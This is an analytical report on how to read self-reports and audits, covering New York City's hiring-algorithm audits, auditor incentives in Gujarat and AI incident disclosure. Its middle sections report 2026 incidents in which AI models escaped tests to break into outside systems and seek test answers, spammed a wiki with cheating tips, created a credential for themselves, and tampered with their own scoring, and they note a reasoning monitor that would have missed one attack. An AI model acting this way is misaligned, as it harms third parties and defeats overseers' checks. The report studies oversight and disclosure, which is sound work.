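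The figures may not describe the employer's own applicants. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data, and an auditor who has too little real data can use invented test data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports, including some where the auditor had used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law does not require them to examine age or disability.

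### Searching 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) tested how much of this material a job applicant could find. They compiled a list of 511 employers and picked 391 at random. Most of the list came from Cornell University's records of who had hired its graduates, and the rest were large internship providers and employers found in a pilot study. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers, so the sample probably contained more employers that had published audits than a sample of ordinary employers would.

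In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers had trained them for an hour and told them to save anything that might be relevant. The researchers then checked the saved documents and removed irrelevant ones, such as privacy notices and diversity reports.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
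|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The study probably undercounts notices, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers email to applicants. It may also miss some audits. At the researchers' request, the organisation Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask what the study had overlooked. Of the 26 that replied, two supplied an audit and another 23 said the law did not apply to them.

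### What a missing audit means

Investigators found no evidence of compliance for about 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know how many of them broke the law. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the employer had to comply. An employer in null compliance may be obeying the law or breaking it.

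The uncertainty comes from how the city defined the tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience therefore needs an audit. If a second employer uses the same tool but weights the three factors equally, it is exempt, although it may reject nearly the same people. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders cannot see who plays that role, and a manager who means to weigh the score equally may rely on it more when there are 500 applications to read.

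An employer without a published audit may therefore be acting lawfully. It may use no such tool, use one in a way the law does not cover, or have given up its tool because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes some employers doing the last of these. But the employer may instead be using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or while it looks for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it prefers to hide.

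Of the 267 employers in the study with jobs open in the city, 14 published an audit. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267, to 100%, if it covered only those 14. Searching more thoroughly for audits would hardly narrow this range, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. Even some of the 14 may have had no duty to publish. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

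### Which results get published

The published audits showed good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have a motive not to publish them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit could give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

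Some evidence suggests that employers act on this motive. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

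Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This sounds far worse than nine in 386, but the two results are compatible. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, and the chances are independent, the probability that a report with 30 ratios contains at least one low ratio is:

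1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 = 0.50

Ratios in the same report are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. But equally biased tools could produce both figures, "2% of ratios" and "half of audits".

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's Office published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Two summaries of the audit are Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers. Both firms gain business if employers worry about enforcement, but their summaries give the same main figures.

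City officials reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

The two teams applied the same law to the same companies, so the difference in their findings must come from how they reviewed them. The department had a formal enforcement workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help. According to the Comptroller's staff, it used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

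The higher count may be wrong. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, and several may concern one company. Some requirements are also open to interpretation. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. But Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A reviewer could count all of these audits as violations or none of them, depending on how strictly they read the requirements.

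The count is also weak evidence about other employers. The city took the names of the 32 companies from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had found audits the companies had published. Reviewing these companies could uncover a flawed audit, but not an employer that had hidden its audit or never commissioned one.

The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two in the period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Lost calls alone do not explain the low number, since the city would have received only about eight complaints even if every call had got through. A more likely reason is that applicants rarely know a tool has assessed them and cannot tell whether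 the law covers it.

### The city's response

The department replied that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had collected little information that could have revealed any. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise. She described its approach as "education-first".

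The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints are so rare, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the city had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the city no such power.

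Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Samuel Levine, who is interested in algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. However, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) lists cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchisees, a used car dealer and others, but none under Local Law 144. As of November 2026, the city does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law, although it may have settled cases quietly.

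### Making silence easier to interpret

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion, but it would also require audits of some tools that barely affect decisions.

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and saw employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. They could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. In the other 12 cases, the employer may have stopped using the tool, skipped the yearly audit or put the new one somewhere hard to find. A central collection would rule out the last explanation, but it would not show whether the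 employer had stopped using the tool or skipped the audit.

The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool, uses a tool it considers exempt, or uses none, and to give its reasons for any exemption. These declarations would still be self-reports, but inspectors could check a random sample of them. If they checked 50 randomly chosen exemption claims and found them all valid, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all such claims were wrong. The city currently has no list of claimed exemptions to sample from.

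This evidence concerns employers that use hiring tools, and most of them lease the tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues could not confirm that any employer in their study had built its own tools, and the law places no duty on vendors. The percentages therefore do not measure how often AI developers hide bad test results.

State laws on frontier AI developers leave less doubt than New York City's law about which companies they cover, but a company may still have to judge when a duty applies. If a rule requires a safety report for every new model, for example, the developer has to decide whether an updated model counts as new. Google DeepMind made a similar judgement, perhaps a reasonable one, when it did not count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship in its reply to the Future of Life Institute. A regulator that finds no report for an updated model cannot tell whether the developer considered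 the model exempt or neglected to report it, unless the developer also has to file its reasons for not reporting.

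## The 2026 break-ins by AI models during security tests, and what incident records show

A company's lack of reported accidents can be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York City. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. Readers can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts with outsiders' records or with what the companies found when they investigated further.

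### Who noticed, and when

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test answers. In what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", its agents filled a dormant German website with messages, including tips on cheating in the company's tests. Anthropic's models attacked several organisations' systems during exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

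The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When it told the public | What it had said | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Made the connection on 20 July | 21 July | Tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Hugging Face's own detection; report by METR and Redwood Research |
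| OpenAI, wiki | Disputed | OpenAI gave no date | 5 September | Nothing else found as severe as the Hugging Face break-in | The wiki's edit history |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Described its monitoring of coding agents in April | METR agreed to investigate |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic | August | 9 September | Reported only three incidents in July | METR agreed to investigate |

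Meta and Google made similar admissions. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) mentions Meta's, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Google's. All of these admissions followed OpenAI's disclosure, which Anthropic says prompted its own review. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the public might have waited much longer to hear about the other break-ins.

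When OpenAI "knew" depends on which staff are counted. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though they should not have been able to do either. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but according to Axios, on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, closed some of the holes and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate properly.

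The wiki incident became public through a record that OpenAI did not control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when.

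Victims can't be relied on to notice a break-in either. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the attack.

### Which parts of the first accounts held up

Anthropic's September assessment confirmed all the admissions in its July report. The three break-ins had happened, and they were at least as serious as the company had said. However, the assessment did not uphold several of the report's reassurances.

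In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had also earlier called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

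The July report described the behaviour of the newest of the three models as somewhat reassuring, because it had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers later reran that model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic's mistake came partly from trusting its models' own self-reports. It had concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation because they wrote this in their reasoning. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In answering follow-up questions, it also admitted possible harm more readily when told in the prompt that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concedes that it should not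 have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. It tested this claim and reported in September that one set of these safeguards would have stopped all three original incidents. However, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real.

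OpenAI's early statements also need careful reading. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) correctly wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but it did not mention that staff had seen warning signs in May. A week later, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios reports that another internal model, from the same family as the then-unreleased Astra, had created an administrator credential for itself inside OpenAI's systems. Both can be true, because OpenAI's statement covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

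The outside checks cover only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, studied the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the break-in, but it was working as the company's adviser. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, also describes access to internal systems, which could help METR find transcripts that Anthropic missed.

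### A report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise promptly reported the collision to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, but left out the dragging.

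The car's cameras had recorded the whole incident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it footage that ended before the dragging, and that the department learned about the rest of the footage from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform officials about the dragging. A poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings, and nobody told the officials about the dragging.

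Cruise paid the federal regulator $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension of its California permits on 24 October 2023 did more damage. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

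A researcher who counted incident reports would have recorded Cruise as having reported its accident. Only the video could show what was wrong with the report. Transcripts and network logs could similarly show what is wrong with reports of AI incidents, if developers keep these records and investigators can demand them.

Like Cruise's report, OpenAI's first account left out important events. But Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when the company filed its report, while OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary and published the missed warnings itself five weeks later. OpenAI's explanation that the people in charge did not understand the warnings' significance is still a self-report, and checking it would require the internal messages from May to July.

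### What a clean record is worth

Admitting a break-in can expose a company to legal scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. A company is unlikely to invite this scrutiny by inventing a failure, so its admission is credible. But OpenAI deserves only limited credit for candour, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing.

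An admission is also some evidence that a company can detect its failures. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had largely not covered safety tests, especially those run by outside partners. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterward. The July disclosure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can find break-ins when it looks for them, but gives little reason to think it would have noticed them at the time.

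How much a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how likely the company is to detect and report a break-in. Call that probability d. Suppose that half of all companies had three break-ins last year, the other half had none, and each break-in has the same independent chance of coming to light. For a company that has reported nothing:

P(had break-ins | no reports) = (1 − d)³ / ((1 − d)³ + 1)

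The probability that the company had break-ins falls from 50% to less than 1% if d is 0.8, but only to 42% if d is 0.1. Two companies with clean records can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and a company that has reported three break-ins may be safer than one that never checks for them.

A company can make its assurances more informative by describing how it searched for incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

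Finding the known incidents was a useful test of the search, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have found all four only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would catch unfamiliar kinds of break-in.

The same caution applies to evaluators. In an August post about its own security, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident, so METR's initial finding deserved only moderate confidence.

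### Minor lapses and voluntary deadlines

Companies sometimes admit failures that harmed nobody. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days later than its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required. It also said some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, which was the more important lapse.

Anthropic made more serious admissions about training in its August 2026 post. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments (practice tasks) it used for training. Human reviewers had also dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms.

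The same post suggests that Anthropic's quality control may have prevented worse incidents. To test the effect of faulty training environments, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, it attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. This is decent evidence that faulty environments are dangerous, but it can't show whether Anthropic has removed enough of them.

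On 16 September, OpenAI announced deadlines for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will have six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, will take longer.

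A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably go on the slowest disclosure track. The six cases OpenAI published with the announcement all came from the two faster tracks, according to *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site The Paper. Employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal would not have helped much with the wiki incident if, as Reuters reported, the leadership already knew about it.

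Deadlines also don't shorten the time it takes to notice a failure. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later, but the earliest dated back to April. The fourth happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Better detection could have led to disclosure months earlier, whereas faster publication would have saved only days or weeks.

Still, the new process is an improvement. The oldest of the six cases dated from the previous October, and OpenAI used to hold such findings until it had several to publish together or a new system card to put them in. It will now publish cases that harmed nobody, and can do so before it fully understands them. But the deadlines are voluntary, and the reporting duties in the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, do not clearly cover an episode like the wiki incident.

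OpenAI warns that its reports are incomplete and cannot show how often its models misbehave. Estimating what they omit requires a second source.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for incidents, using two lists instead of two catches.

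Suppose a company's log contains 20 incidents, an outside database contains 15 incidents at the same company, and five appear in both. The log therefore includes a third of the incidents in the database. If it also includes a third of all incidents, the total must be three times 20:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 different incidents (20 + 15 − 5), so another 30 are on neither.

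The estimate is sensitive to how researchers match the entries. Missing one of the five shared incidents raises it to 75 (20 × 15 / 4), and wrongly matching one more pair lowers it to 50 (20 × 15 / 6). Such mistakes are easy to make because Anthropic counts four runs that attacked the same company as one incident, while an outsider might count them as four.

A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Well-publicised incidents break this assumption. A break-in that makes the news is likely to enter an outside database, and the company is likely to log it too, if only because journalists have asked about it. The extra overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

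For example, suppose there are 110 incidents. Ten are famous and appear in both the company's log and the database. Of the 100 obscure ones, 20 are in the company's log and 10 are in the database, including two that are in both.

| Incidents | True number | In the log | In the database | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
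| All together | 110 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 50 |

The combined calculation gives 50 (30 × 20 / 12), less than half the true number. Estimating the famous and obscure incidents separately and adding the results gives the right answer. In practice, researchers can only divide incidents roughly by publicity, so some of the bias will remain.

But if a company's log covers only internal tests and the database covers mostly customers' complaints, few incidents will be on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

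Existing lists of AI incidents depend heavily on the companies or the press. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Because all 24 already appear in the companies' own publications, using them to estimate how many incidents the companies missed would give zero. The counts would also make Anthropic look seven times as accident-prone as OpenAI, when it may simply have written more about its failures. Companies shared two other incidents on METR's list anonymously, so some companies evidently know of incidents that they have not published under their own names.

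Other databases depend on news coverage. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, bases its classification on a news article's account. An incident that no journalist wrote about would be unlikely to appear in such a database.

Anthropic's two searches can also serve as lists. The July search found three incidents, and the September search found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, the number Anthropic has already found, but four is better read as a minimum because the searches were not independent. The same company searched overlapping records for the same kind of event, and whatever made a break-in hard to spot in July could have hidden it again in September. The wiki's edit history is closer to an independent second list, because it recorded the agents'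 posts whether or not anyone at OpenAI noticed them.

### A reporting rate from hospitals

Researchers can measure under-reporting directly in hospitals, because patients' medical records often reveal harm that nobody reported. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services used reviews of these records to identify cases in which hospital care had harmed Medicare patients. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported those cases internally. All of the hospitals had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only about 14% of the cases.

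Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen about 62% of all the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported on that occasion. Deliberate concealment was not the main explanation hospitals gave.

Staff at AI companies have also failed to recognise incidents. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid warnings about training environments. Requiring staff to report incidents can't help much if they don't recognise them. But the 14% figure should not be applied to AI developers, because their software records far more of what happens than a nurse can write down.

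An outside investigator could not realistically measure an AI company's detection rate for rare incidents by reading random transcripts. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million of the transcripts it searched. It would be more practical to plant realistic but harmless simulated break-ins in the logs, without telling the staff who monitor them, and count how many the staff report. If they reported 14 out of 20, the detection rate for incidents of that kind would be about 70%, and a record with no reported incidents would be some evidence that few or none had occurred.

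## Auditors paid by those they audit: an experiment in Gujarat and the new rules for AI companies

An honest outsider who inspects a company's records can confirm or correct its self-reports. But an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client. Under New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms, employers choose and pay their own auditors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay for some of the outside tests of their models. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, provides some of the best evidence on how much this incentive affects audits and how to fix the problem.

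### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution in wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

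Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

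The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants to use it in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

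In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A 20% chance of a second measurement is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who falsifies several readings runs that risk each time. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of five falsified readings will be re-measured is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

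### Fewer false reports and less pollution

To check how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also had pollution re-measured at a sample of plants that still used it, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the re-measurements found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading looks legal but not conspicuously good. Only 19% of the re-measurements fell in that range.

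The following estimates cover eight air and water pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to re-measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, the false positive rate (the share of illegal readings that auditors reported as legal) fell from 65% (28.8 / 44.3) to 14% (5.4 / 38.5), and the share of compliance reports that were true rose from about 66% to 92%. Pollution varies from day to day, so even honest readings would sometimes differ from the re-measurements, but chance would not favour the factories so consistently.

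Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when it found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit.

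### Which reform deserves the credit

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it. The sample was too small to test random assignment, central payment and re-measurement separately.

The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, and the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The separate evidence about re-measurement is even weaker.

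Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms reinforce each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if they were not randomly assigned. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

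The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, although the figures depend on strong assumptions. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The two-year experiment was too short to show whether auditors and those who recheck their work would eventually collude.

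### Defence contractors who score themselves

The US Defense Department has found it harder to replace self-reports with outside checks. Its contractors score their own compliance with a set of cybersecurity requirements, on a scale from minus 203 to plus 110. In October 2024 the department issued a final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), for a certification programme to verify that contractors had put the required security in place. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, contractors handling certain sensitive information would need either a yearly self-assessment or an assessment by a certified outsider every three years. The department would assess those with the most sensitive information.

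MeriTalk (2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors whose scores rose while their confidence in them fell.

| Year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that the score was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Contractors had little reason to invent the negative average score of 2024, but the later scores need more support. Security may have improved, and the prospect of outside assessment may have made contractors more aware of what they could not prove. Some may also have raised their scores to protect their contracts. The survey does not compare the scores with government assessments of the same companies, so it cannot show how much each factor affected them. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, and the company that commissioned the survey sells compliance services.

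On 13 July 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase of the programme that would have expanded outside assessment from November. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials blamed prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. During a review, the department is relying on self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

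The Small Business Administration estimated that certification cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of businesses are similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. Most of the money goes to meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, which an honest self-assessment also requires.

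The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) found no quality check to ensure that only qualified organisations received authorisation as assessors.

### The terms on which outsiders test AI models

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, describes an industry in which developers decide whether to allow outside tests and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund the evaluators. Even an evaluator that refuses payment is not independent, because it could lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

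An evaluator can avoid this pressure by testing only what is publicly available. METR labels its evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships with the developers, and its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. But an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model or inspect internal records without the company's help.

Companies often give evaluators only limited access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and study the answers. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and internal activity. Evaluators may also need training details, logs and internal documents to check a company's claims about its procedures. According to the proposal, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals, and most had no more than a few weeks for their tests, sometimes only days. Companies sometimes changed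 a model during an evaluation, which could invalidate earlier results.

Evaluators need good software as well as access. OpenAI points out that a model's performance depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that lets it use tools and recover from mistakes. An evaluator with a poor harness could honestly report that a dangerous model is harmless.

Deeper access can help auditors find problems. In autumn 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents that the company says it has since addressed, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

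AI evaluation also differs from the Gujarat audits in who controls publication. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator even under the old system, while many AI evaluators need a company's permission to publish what they learned before a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Gujarat's experience suggests that this would not be enough, since a regulator can receive every report and still learn little if auditors skew the results.

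Rechecking is probably the hardest part to copy. Engineers can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit. AI evaluators often leave out details of their prompts and settings, and small differences can change the result. They also disagree about what counts as dangerous. A second team would need the same version of the model and a full record of the first team's method.

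On the other hand, there are few frontier models to recheck. If developers released 20 a year, rechecking 20% would mean only four second evaluations, so a regulator could recheck a much larger share. Random assignment would be harder, because there may be only one or two qualified evaluators for a subject such as biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies.

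The proposal leaves open who should pay. Its options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but it says evidence about them is limited. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for such work.

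### What companies do with the findings

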